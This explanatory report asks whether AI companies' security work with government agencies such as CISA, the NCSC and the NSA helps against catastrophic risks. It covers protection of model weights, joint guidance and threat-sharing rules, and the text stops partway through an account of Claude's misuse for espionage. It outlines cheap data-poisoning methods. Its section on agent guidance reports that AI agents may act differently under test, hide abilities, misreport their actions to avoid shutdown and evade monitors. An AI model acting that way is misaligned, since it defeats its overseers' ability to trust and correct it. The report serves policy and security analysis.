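# Do AI companies' security partnerships with government agencies help with catastrophic risks?

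## The agencies, the companies and the claim

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies build the most capable AI systems, and banks, hospitals, software firms and governments pay to use them. These customers want assurance that the systems will not leak their data or let intruders into their networks. Security agencies in the United States and the United Kingdom want much the same, and since 2023 they have worked with AI companies and outside researchers on guidance that ordinary businesses can follow.

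The claim is that this security work, which many customers want, also builds relationships that companies and agencies can later use to pass on warnings about much larger dangers. A company that helps an agency write advice on, say, protecting chatbots from malicious inputs gets to know the officials there. Its staff learn whom to call, its lawyers settle what each side may pass on, and a few employees may gain permission to see classified information. If the company later finds that a foreign state is trying to steal its best model, or that the model can break into the software that runs power stations, it already knows which official to call, and the official has some reason to believe the caller.

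The claim that these partnerships help with catastrophic risks depends on several steps, and the announcement of a partnership is evidence for only the first. The claim would be convenient if true, because paying customers fund commercial security work whether or not they expect a catastrophe.

### Whom the agencies serve

Five public bodies do most of this work on the government side. They depend largely on companies' willingness to cooperate, so their relationships with those companies matter a great deal.

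The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is a civilian agency that Congress created in 2018 inside the Department of Homeland Security. It leads on the federal government's cybersecurity and coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. It oversees partnerships with industry across 16 sectors, and the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* reports that the coordinating bodies have let companies and officials discuss problems confidentially. CISA can issue binding directives to federal agencies, but a private AI company is generally free to ignore its advice. ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that a June 2026 executive order gave CISA and other agencies more AI work, including new guidance and a clearinghouse for software flaws. CISA has fewer people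 to do this work, having lost about a third of its staff since January 2025, according to its Wikipedia article, *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency*. It also loses contacts when the staff who held them leave.

Its nearest British counterpart is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the public-facing part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The government created the NCSC in 2016 by combining parts of GCHQ and of MI5, the domestic security service. The NCSC is not a regulator. It helps businesses, public bodies and individuals, and its advice is free and confidential. It gives priority to the incidents that matter most to the national interest. Because it belongs to GCHQ, its staff can use intelligence to work out who attacked a victim and why. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, explains that the NCSC's legal duties as the national incident response team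 include building relationships with private companies.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, exists to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. AISI tests new models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta but has no power to approve or ban the models, according to Eastern Eye. In July 2026 the government scrapped the technology ministry that housed AISI and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). Three months later ministers promised AISI another £120 million, which The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked to growing worry about AI-enabled hacking.

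### The American renaming

The other two bodies are American, and both changed their names in the autumn of 2026. On September 22 President Trump announced that official documents would refer to AI as "super intelligence" (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). A week later he signed an order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites and reports. The order, reproduced in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, takes its definition from the existing statute on artificial intelligence, so the legal meaning stayed the same.

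This can cause confusion because researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field, while a federal page about "SI security" mostly concerns systems that companies already sell. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that agencies were still mixing the two terms in December. Older documents keep their original wording, including the June order on cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

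One of the two renamed bodies belongs to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. AP's *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center* reports that the agency's outgoing director, General Paul Nakasone, announced the NSA AI Security Center in September 2023. He placed it in the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where NSA staff work with private industry to protect defense contractors from adversaries, chiefly China and Russia. The NSA's web page *Super Intelligence Security Center* uses the new name, defines the center's job as keeping AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", and includes theft among the threats. The center's mandate covers national security systems and the defense industry, so an AI company that sells mainly to ordinary businesses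 is more a partner with useful knowledge than a client.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. It replaced the US AI Safety Institute in a reform announced in June 2025 and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). NIST's web page gives its new title as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISI is the government's main point of contact for AI companies on testing. It signs voluntary agreements with them and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also coordinates with the intelligence agencies.

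The agencies' mandates already give some reason to doubt the claim. AISI and CAISI study severe risks as part of their ordinary work, so a company can bring them such a risk without first writing guidance for businesses. More evidence is needed that commercial security work helps with these risks at CISA, the NCSC and the NSA.

### Weights, channels and clearances

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behavior. Whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring, and avoids the cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND, says that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly cost $78 million to train but an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words) to run. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without taking its weights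 by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation.

A trusted channel is a standing arrangement for named people at a company and an agency to exchange sensitive information under agreed rules. A hotline open to any hacking victim is useful but does not qualify. A security clearance is a government's decision that a person, or a company's facility, may receive classified information. A company with a channel but no clearance can report everything it knows, but officials may be unable to share classified information in return.

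Catastrophic risks are risks of harm on a national or global scale, as opposed to the ordinary losses that businesses pay to prevent. Examples include the theft of model weights by a foreign state and AI-enabled attacks on a country's power grid. The line between ordinary and catastrophic is not sharp. The destructive malware NotPetya, for example, spread through ordinary corporate networks, and RAND puts the total damage above $10 billion.

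### The RAND security levels

RAND also supplied the scale that people in the field use to rate how well a company protects its weights. The scale runs from SL1 to SL5, and each level corresponds to an attacker with a given number of people, amount of time and budget for one operation. The figures below come from the attacker definitions reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

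| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of one operation | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login; staff have only the access they need |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stay on servers and off laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | More than one person must approve sensitive access; a program against insider threats |
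| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Isolated storage for weights; hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with state resources | A completely isolated network; protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence |

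Each level includes everything below it. A company gets much of SL1 by renting from a modern cloud provider and switching on standard protections. SL2 is industry best practice applied without gaps, but it doesn't cover threats from insiders, who are among the biggest risks at that stage. At SL3, defenders assume that an attacker already has unexpected access, perhaps as an employee. At SL4, they stop relying on software alone at critical points and build limits into the hardware. RAND judged that SL5 was out of reach in 2024 and would probably require help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first attempt to turn SL5 into a working standard. Frontier companies were at roughly SL3 in 2026, according to the newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

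The top of the scale is much less certain than the bottom. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on what belongs in SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

### Where a bank and a lab part ways

Under SL3, for example, more than one person must approve a sensitive action. A bank can apply this rule to large transfers so that no single clerk can empty an account, and an AI lab can apply it to its weights so that no single engineer can copy them. Both need to know who is logged in and to keep records that nobody can quietly alter, and they can buy the same products to do so. An agency that explains how to set this up helps both equally. Several of RAND's experts pointed out that many organizations outside AI already use the measures at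 the lower levels.

At the higher security levels, the needs of AI companies diverge from those of businesses such as banks. SL4 limits how fast data can leave. Model weights often take up terabytes, and with a cap of one megabit per second, a single terabyte would take about 93 days to get out, long enough for someone to notice. The same cap would do little for a bank, because a million customer records of one kilobyte each would be gone in a little over two hours. Specialists disagree about such limits even for weights. Some of RAND's experts called them very useful, and others said they could not work without badly hurting legitimate use. A completely isolated network, as in SL5, would stop most banks from doing business at all.

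A bank can weigh the price of a security measure against its own losses from a theft. But if a state steals the weights of a dangerous model, much of the harm may fall on people who never dealt with the company that built it. Sella Nevo, one of the study's authors, said in a RAND announcement (2024) that AI security was until recently "primarily a commercial concern". Commercial demand will fund SL2 and perhaps much of SL3, but it gives a company little reason to go further.

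Government help also starts to matter at about that point. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how to protect algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model, and concluded that the two highest levels might require support from the national security community, for instance to vet staff to government standards. So if guidance for ordinary businesses helps against the gravest threats, it probably does so more by bringing people together than through the measures it recommends.

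### Four questions

Four questions take the claim apart, and a "no" to any of them breaks it.

1. Did a relationship form? Two logos on a document may reflect a few emails. Repeated contact between the same people is better evidence.
2. What access did it give? The answer might be a trusted channel, a clearance or early sight of a model, or it might be an invitation to a conference.
3. Did anyone later use it for a catastrophic-risk concern?
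4. Did the commercial security work cause that use?

The last is the hardest. A company might write guidance with CISA in 2024 and then tell CISA in 2026 about an attempt to steal its weights. That sequence fits the claim, but it could easily occur if the claim were false. Models grew more capable over those two years, which gave companies more to protect and agencies more reason to take an interest, and that growth alone could have led to both the guidance and the warning. The company might also have reached an agency without the partnership. AI companies can call CAISI, the NCSC advises victims who have never spoken to it before, and a large company may well employ a former official who knows whom to contact.

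Better evidence would connect the two events by more than their dates. It might show that the same people handled both, that the warning went out under an agreement signed for the earlier work, or that someone involved says the old contact decided whom they called. It would also help to compare companies that have no such history. If they reach the same officials just as fast, the history did little. A partnership on nuclear safeguards is a useful comparison because it dealt with catastrophic risk from the start, so it gives some idea of how much access a company can get without starting from what ordinary businesses want.

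Secrecy makes the third question hard to answer. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most serious state attacks they knew of had never become public. A warning about such an attack would probably stay secret too, so a lack of public reports is only weak evidence that nobody used a channel to send one.

Who holds the relationship with an agency also matters. A company's relationship can rest on a signed agreement and outlast the people who negotiated it, and the company can offer an unreleased model for testing or the logs of an attack. A safety researcher relies mainly on personal reputation. The researcher's relationship with the agency moves with them when they change jobs and may end when their contact there retires, and a confidentiality agreement may restrict what they can report. However, the researcher can warn the agency about the company itself,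 which the company's lawyers are unlikely to do.

Such personal ties can form without any commercial project. For its 2024 study of the theft of model weights, by states among others, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six national security officials and fourteen senior staff of frontier AI companies, and held workshops where experts could debate in person. RAND's acknowledgements include Jade Leung, who in September 2026 became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the UK's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). A lab gains or loses relationships when people with contacts like hers join or leave, even if it signs no agreement.

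## Joint government guidance on securing AI systems, 2023 to 2026

The most visible product of the agencies' work with AI companies is a series of free documents on securing AI systems. Agencies from several countries published the five main ones between November 2023 and May 2026. If the partnerships help with catastrophic risks, drafting these documents should have introduced company staff to officials, and the advice itself might help protect model weights or infrastructure.

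### The guidelines of November 2023

The series began with *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which Britain's NCSC developed with CISA. Another 21 agencies and ministries signed the guidelines, including the NSA and the FBI. The signatories came from 18 countries. The acknowledgements list 17 outside contributors. Eleven are companies: Anthropic, Databricks, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Imbue, Inflection, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir and Scale AI. The other six are research bodies: RAND, the Alan Turing Institute, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and two Stanford programs, one on AI safety and one on technology and geopolitics.

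The agencies wrote the guidelines mainly for organizations that build products on a hosted model or through another company's API. A typical reader would be a software firm that adds a chatbot to its accounting package. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were therefore largely helping to advise their own customers, which makes the guidelines a clear example of security work that has market demand.

The advice covers the design, development, deployment and daily operation of AI systems. A firm should first work out who might attack the system and how a successful attack would affect users and wider society. It should check the security of any outside company that supplies its model, and treat a downloaded model as untrusted code, because the file can contain hidden instructions that run on the machine that loads it. Before release, the firm should test the system against attack. Afterwards, it should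 log user inputs, send out updates automatically and share what it learns with others in the field.

SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) called the joint guidance "a curious collection of common sense suggestions" that repeated long-held security principles. The agencies had deliberately kept it close to existing NCSC and NIST advice on ordinary software.

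The passage on model weights is short. The agencies warn that an attacker can copy a model directly, by taking its weights, or indirectly, by querying it and reconstructing what it does, which is close to distillation. They recommend standard cybersecurity practice against both, plus controls on the query interface that detect and block attempts to extract confidential information. Elsewhere they ask firms to restrict access to models and to keep sensitive code and data in separate environments. They also advise developers to compute and share a cryptographic hash of each model file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Customers can use the hash to detect tampering, but it doesn't prevent anyone from copying the model.

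The agencies say little about catastrophic risk. They leave safety testing out of scope but ask firms to protect their records of a model's potentially unsafe capabilities. Their reading list includes *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2023 paper from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

### The NSA's information sheets

The NSA AI Security Center led its first guidance, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (NSA, 2024), in April 2024. The guidance lists seven agencies from the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand as authors and credits no company or research body. It is for organizations that use their own machines or a private cloud to run a model somebody else built. In its announcement, the NSA (2024) said the guidance was intended for defense contractors and the owners of national security systems but would also suit anyone bringing AI into a managed environment.

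Much of the sheet applies ordinary IT practice to AI. An organization should inspect an imported model in a separate zone before putting it to work, for example, and hire outside experts to attack the finished system. On weights, however, the agencies were far more specific than in 2023. They recommended these measures:

- Only a set of privileged users should have access to the weights, and it should take two people to use that access.
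- Stored weights should stay encrypted, with the keys in a hardware security module, a device built to resist tampering.
- Interfaces should return only the data that a task needs, which makes it harder to extract information from the model.
- Where feasible, staff should switch off hardware connections they do not need and guard against attackers who read stray signals from the equipment.
- The weights themselves should sit in a protected vault, a hardware security module or a separate and highly restricted part of the network.

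The agencies explained why weights deserve this care: they embody the computing power, data and technical refinements that went into training.

A year later the center released the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written by six agencies, this time without Canada's. It again lists no outside contributors. The guidance is for organizations that use AI in their daily work, and the NSA (2025) recommended it especially to system owners and administrators in the Defense Department and at its contractors. It sets out ten practices, such as recording where data came from, digitally signing each revision and properly erasing old drives. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out in its summary, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems*, that these practices are not specific to AI.

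The pages on data poisoning are more specific to AI. Many training datasets are lists of web addresses, some of which expire. An attacker can buy the expired addresses, put up altered content and wait for developers to download it. The agencies estimate that an attacker can often buy enough of a dataset to poison it effectively for about $1,000, and in one case for $60. Another method exploits Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its text on a known schedule. Someone who edits pages just before a copy is published can get false material into it before volunteers notice. The agencies cite an analysis in which an attacker could poison as much as 6.5% of the site this way.

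Poisoned data could do damage on a large scale, because other developers build on a model without knowing it is compromised. The 2025 sheet does not cover weight theft. It discusses how an attacker might tamper with a model's parameters, but gives no advice on keeping them secret.

### Industrial plants and AI agents

The next two documents covered subjects closer to catastrophic risk. In December 2025, CISA, its Australian counterpart and seven other agencies from the US, the UK, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as dam gates or wastewater pumps. The guidance is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure.

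The agencies give these operators four principles: understand AI's particular risks, ask whether the plant has a good reason to use it, set up rules and testing, and build in human oversight and failsafes. They say operators usually use simpler predictive models near the machinery, for example to spot a failing part, and large language models mostly on the office side. Either kind can cause problems even when no one attacks it. A model may lose accuracy as the plant changes, its false alarms may distract workers on shift, and workers may forget how to run the equipment by hand.

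This guidance covers AI that an operator chooses to install. It would help protect that AI from an intruder who tried to manipulate it. But a foreign state using its own AI to break into a power company is a different problem, and the company may not use any AI at all.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published on May 1, gives guidance on agents. These are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and can use tools such as email or a company's databases. Six agencies wrote it, including CISA, the NSA and the NCSC, and they credited no companies. The guidance is for governments, infrastructure operators and industry, including the firms that develop agents. The agencies mainly advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, never give them broad access, and require a person's approval before any action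 where a mistake would have serious consequences.

They give the example of a company that lets an agent install software patches and gives it permission to change files anywhere. A malicious employee asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, which deletes the record of who entered the network.

Other parts of the guidance resemble research on AI safety. The agencies warn that an agent told to keep a system running might disable security updates because they require a restart, and that agents may behave differently when tested. They add that some AI systems have hidden their abilities or given false information, and that, to avoid a shutdown, an agent might misrepresent what it has done. They advise operators to check regularly whether an agent can get around its monitors. The document has no advice on protecting model weights.

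This overlap makes the claim somewhat more plausible. Officials had little reason to discuss deceptive AI with the labs when businesses first asked for help with chatbots, but they do now that they advise businesses on agents. The agencies also recommend that security staff coordinate with major AI developers on threats, and refer them to a CISA playbook on sharing information. But a common subject only creates an opportunity, and only a record of an actual warning would show that somebody used it.

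According to ExecutiveGov, in October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA extended this kind of guidance to AI agents that act without instruction. The practices are voluntary and meant for frontier developers, and members of a NIST consortium gave feedback on them.

### Criminals and states

The 2023 guidelines and the 2024 sheet contain the main advice on protecting model weights, but neither defines the kind of attacker that following the advice should stop. The agencies leave readers to judge the threat themselves. RAND's security levels do define attackers, so they offer a rough way to estimate which ones the advice would stop.

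By that measure the 2023 passage sits at about SL1 or SL2, enough to stop many common criminals but not a state.

The 2024 sheet goes much further. It includes a two-person rule, which is an SL3 measure, and isolated storage for weights, which appears at SL4. A criminal gang would find it hard to steal from an organization that did everything on the list, and a state would have to make a serious effort.

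A determined state would probably still succeed in stealing a model's weights. The sheet includes no limit on how fast data can leave the building, a measure RAND places at SL4. It advises organizations to watch for insider threats but does not include vetting staff to government standards. Encryption protects the stored weights, but the organization has to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder on the right server may be able to take them then. Even if the more optimistic of RAND's experts are right about SL3, an organization would have to carry out the measures thoroughly, and the NSA and its partners offer many of them only as examples.

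The stronger advice, in the 2024 sheet, is also meant for organizations with less to lose, because they run models that others developed. If the developer lets anyone download the model, the organization only needs to protect its own changes to the weights. The lab that trained a frontier model holds the weights that a state would most like to steal, but for design and development the NSA refers readers back to the 2023 guidelines, which have a few sentences on standard practice. A lab can apply the 2024 sheet to its own servers, though a competent security team would already know these measures.

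Customers could in principle push the labs to improve their security. The 2023 guidelines include a check on a model provider's security before a firm relies on it. In later sheets, the NSA and its partners suggest that customers require the developer to provide an analysis of likely attacks and consider asking for a formal assurance that its training data is free of known tampering. These requests are sensible but mostly concern harm to the customer. If a foreign state steals a provider's model weights, a bank that uses the model can go on using it as before and may never learn of the theft.

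### Evidence of adoption

Reposts of the guidance show that somebody thought it worth passing on, but not that anyone followed it. The American Hospital Association reposted the NCSC guidelines within two days of their release. The website of the body that regulates lawyers in Illinois carries text from the NSA's 2024 sheet, including its advice to encrypt model weights, though few law firms would have much use for that advice.

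In *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, Claire W of the NCSC promised that the agency and CISA would review the guidelines regularly, and invited feedback on how organizations had implemented them. That feedback would be much better evidence of whether organizations use the guidelines than the number of copies online.

When the guidance on AI agents came out, some organizations were apparently already using agents in ways that went beyond what the agencies considered safe. CISA (2026) noted in its announcement that organizations were increasingly building agents into mission-critical environments, but the guidance recommends them only for low-risk tasks. To comply, these organizations would have to take agents out of important work.

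The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote that many organizations cite the lack of strong security standards as a reason to delay or abandon plans for AI agents. Its source is from 2025, before the agencies published their guidance on agents, so this concern may be less common now. The institute also quotes a 2026 statement from CAISI that security worries were hindering the adoption of agents inside the US government. If so, US departments still had these worries after three years of joint guidance.

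### What contributors gained

When a company contributes to a document like this, the agency usually sends it a draft, someone at the company comments, and officials decide which comments to accept. There may also be calls or a workshop. At a minimum, each side learns the name of someone at the other.

Workshops can produce useful introductions. NIST invited people from government, industry and academia to a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, partly to learn how they already dealt with such incidents. The speakers listed by NIST (2026) included Robert Saul, who manages the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers respond to security incidents. Knowing him would help an official respond to an attack on a model in Amazon's cloud.

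An introduction of this sort falls well short of a trusted channel. Two people can exchange comments on a draft without security clearances or an agreement between their employers on how to handle secrets. The 2023 guidelines and the NSA's sheets are labeled TLP:CLEAR, which means anyone may share them. A company could help write all of them without its lawyers deciding what it would tell an agency after a theft.

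The 2023 acknowledgements name organizations but no individuals, which makes it hard to trace what became of the contacts. NCSC's launch statement, *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, describes the guidelines as written in partnership with industry. The agency planned an event for 100 guests from industry, governments and international bodies, with Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute on the panel. But neither this statement nor Claire W's post explains what OpenAI or Anthropic contributed, or whether their staff and the officials kept in touch. A first-hand account from someone on either side would be better evidence than the list of organizations.

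The 2024 and 2025 sheets and the guidance on agents credit no companies, but this is only weak evidence that the agencies involved companies less. The agencies may well have stopped naming them, because the NSA describes partnerships with industry as one of the purposes of its AI Security Center. But CISA's staff losses may have ended some of the contacts made in 2023.

Some contributors also had other ways to meet officials. RAND is on the 2023 list, but it also came into contact with officials and labs through interviews for its 2024 study of model weight theft. Because the field is so small, it is hard to tell which contacts came from which project.

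The order of events in 2023 is also a problem for the claim, which requires the guidance for ordinary businesses to have come before the largest labs' talks with governments about severe risks. Claire W presents the guidelines as a continuation of two earlier efforts. Leading AI companies had made voluntary commitments in the US that July, and the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park had brought governments and technology companies together at the start of November to discuss the risks of the most advanced AI. The largest labs were therefore already talking with governments about severe risks before the guidance came out.

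## CISA's information sharing and AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure

Security guidance helps a company protect its systems, but a company that discovers an attack also needs to know whom to tell. In 2024 and 2025, CISA rehearsed attacks with AI companies and then published instructions for reporting a real one. This work came closer to a trusted channel than the joint guidance did, because it covered what happens after a company reports an attack.

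### The exercises

CISA created the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) in August 2021 to plan for and respond to cyberattacks with large technology and security firms. Membership is voluntary. The idea is that analysts who already exchange information will work together faster in a crisis. The collaborative later set up a group for AI, JCDC.AI, which held two tabletop exercises, in June and September 2024. Participants in a tabletop exercise talk through an invented incident and explain at each stage what their organization would do and whom it would call.

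According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, officials wanted to learn what companies could share about an incident involving an AI-enabled system, how they would handle one with several stages, and where company and government plans fell short. In the second exercise, AI companies and infrastructure operators tested a draft of the reporting instructions.

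Microsoft hosted one exercise, and Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, hosted the other. CISA reported that about 150 specialists from industry, the US government and other countries took part. Its announcement quotes staff from Cisco, HiddenLayer, Palo Alto Networks, Protect AI and Stability AI. Stability AI is known for its image generators, and the other four sell security or networking products to businesses, so most of these companies were already in the business of AI security. The announcement does not mention OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, though some of their staff may well have attended, given the number of participants.

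Some relationships probably formed, since people from both sides met in person and worked on the same problem, and some presumably came twice. It is unclear how many participants were still in touch a year later.

### The playbook

CISA published the result, the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, in January 2025. It explains how companies can voluntarily share information about incidents and flaws in AI systems, and what CISA may do with that information. CISA's director, Jen Easterly, promised regular updates, but she left office within a week, when the administration changed. The playbook stayed in use at least as a reference, since the agencies' May 2026 guidance on AI agents still referred security staff to it.

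CISA designed the playbook mainly for attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with a hospital's diagnostic model. A lab that finds a customer using its model to attack someone else has a different problem, since nobody has broken into the lab. The playbook's procedure still fits reasonably well, as an attack on a power utility illustrates.

### An attack on a power utility

Suppose an AI company's monitoring flags a user who claims to be a security tester. This person has used the company's model to map a power utility's network, write code to exploit a flaw in the utility's remote login software, and sort through stolen passwords.

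A lab first has to decide whether a case of misuse deserves a report to CISA. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, or about 16 a week. A lab could hardly report every such account, so somebody has to pick out the serious ones. Anthropic concluded that high-risk users now stand out by how they orchestrate the AI's work, so technical skill is a poor guide. An attack on a power utility would deserve a report, but many other cases would be harder to judge.

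The report should describe what happened and when and how the lab noticed. It should include technical traces that others can search for, such as the internet addresses the attacker used and the code the model wrote, as well as the attacker's methods, the likely target and what the lab has done so far, such as closing the account. The lab may not know whether the attack worked, because it can see the commands the model wrote but perhaps not what happened on the utility's network.

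Each piece of information then gets a handling label under the Traffic Light Protocol, which security teams around the world use. The labels are not legally binding, but a recipient who ignored them would soon stop receiving reports.

| Label | Who may see the information | What a lab might mark this way |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the people who receive it directly | The utility's name, while the intruder is still inside |
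| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's organization | Details of the account and how its owner paid |
| TLP:AMBER | The recipient's organization and its clients, if they need to know | The attacker's internet addresses |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | A description of how the attacker misled the model |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | General advice, once the danger has passed |

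The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, also abbreviated CISA, lets companies share "cyber threat indicators", meaning information needed to describe or identify a threat, despite other laws that might forbid it. It also protects companies from lawsuits over the sharing and exempts the information from public records requests. Before sharing, a company must remove personal details that it knows are unrelated to the threat. In this case the lab would keep the attacker's addresses and delete, for example, the names of utility employees whose passwords the attacker had collected.

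To get the protection from lawsuits, a company generally has to send the information through the process that the Department of Homeland Security runs, which in practice means CISA. CISA then passes indicators on to other departments, including Energy, Defense and Justice. A lab that first calls a contact at the FBI or the NSA may not have the same protection for that call.

After receiving the report, CISA can compare it with others, warn the utility, alert other utilities and publish an advisory. It can also send the lab clues from the utility's network, so the lab can search its logs for the attacker's other accounts. Those clues would be the most useful thing CISA could send back, because neither side can see the whole attack alone. However, CISA describes these as actions it may take, so the lab has no right to an answer. And if the NSA knows that the addresses belong to a foreign military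 unit, a lab without cleared staff may never find out.

The playbook therefore offers much of what a trusted channel needs: a known recipient, agreed labels and a law that supports sharing. It does not offer security clearances, and the law suits some warnings better than others. If a lab's own test shows that its unreleased model could break into a power station, that result is not obviously a threat indicator, so the lab's lawyers may hesitate to let it tell officials.

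### A law that keeps expiring

Congress set the 2015 law to expire after ten years. It has lapsed twice, once during the government shutdown of autumn 2025 and again in early 2026 (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). The current extension ends on December 11, 2026.

Few people in Congress or industry seem to oppose the law. The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for it and insists that any long renewal include a free speech provision, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The House put a renewal through 2035 into its annual defense bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations wrote to congressional leaders on November 1 to keep it there. The House version would also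 define AI and require the government to be able to share indicators in real time. Experts who spoke to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, also wanted a long renewal, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

During a lapse, anyone can still call CISA, and information that companies shared earlier stays protected. But the lab in the example would need its lawyers to check whether privacy law allowed it to hand over parts of a customer's conversations. That could take days, and the lawyers might say no. The risk of further lapses also makes companies less willing to build automatic sharing systems, since they may have to switch them off every few months.

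### Fewer people and fewer meetings

The administration asked Congress to cut CISA's fiscal year 2026 budget by about $495 million, roughly a sixth, and eliminate 1,083 positions. Many employees left before Congress made a decision. Some of the remaining leaders have served only in an acting capacity, including the heads of cybersecurity and threat hunting in October 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat*.

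Group meetings with infrastructure companies became legally harder in March 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council. The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires groups that advise the government to meet in public, but meetings held through the council were exempt. By early 2026, the department was working on a replacement.

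This matters little when a single lab reports an attack to CISA, because passing on facts does not make the lab an advisory committee. But if twenty companies meet with officials to agree on what the government should do about AI-enabled attacks, the law may well apply, and cautious lawyers will advise their clients not to attend. The loss therefore mostly affects joint planning of the kind that the 2024 exercises began.

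In July 2025, six months after the playbook came out, the administration's AI Action Plan called for a new center under the Department of Homeland Security to share information about threats to AI. This suggests that officials did not think the collaborative was enough.

### How earlier sharing programs fared

CISA had tried to get companies to share information before the playbook. After the 2015 law passed, the Department of Homeland Security built Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service through which computers at companies and agencies exchange threat indicators automatically. It had everything people now ask for in an AI information-sharing channel, including legal protection and speed.

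In September 2024 the department's inspector general reported that the number of participants in CISA's information-sharing program had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93%. Much of the drop in indicators came from one federal agency, which stopped contributing over security concerns. The inspector general had found in a 2020 audit that CISA had attracted more participants but made little progress on the quality of what they shared. An internet address doesn't help a defender much without information about who used it or for what.

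These audits cover a mass feed of technical data. A small group of people who know one another might do better, and the collaborative adds that personal contact. The audits still justify caution, because a channel can lose most of its traffic while its legal basis stays intact, and a program that seems to have hundreds of members may depend heavily on one of them.

In March 2024, the GAO reported on CISA's help with operational technology, a part of the agency's work that matters more for the power utility. Of the 13 outside organizations the GAO asked, 12 described good experiences. But CISA had only four employees and five contractors on its team for hunting threats and responding to attacks on such systems. CISA's own officials said this was too few to deal with significant attacks in several places at once. Even before the cuts, the best report from an AI lab would have gone to a team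 of only nine people.

### Claude and the espionage campaign

The first major public test came in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that a group had used its model Claude to spy on about 30 organizations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The intruders got into a small number of the organizations.

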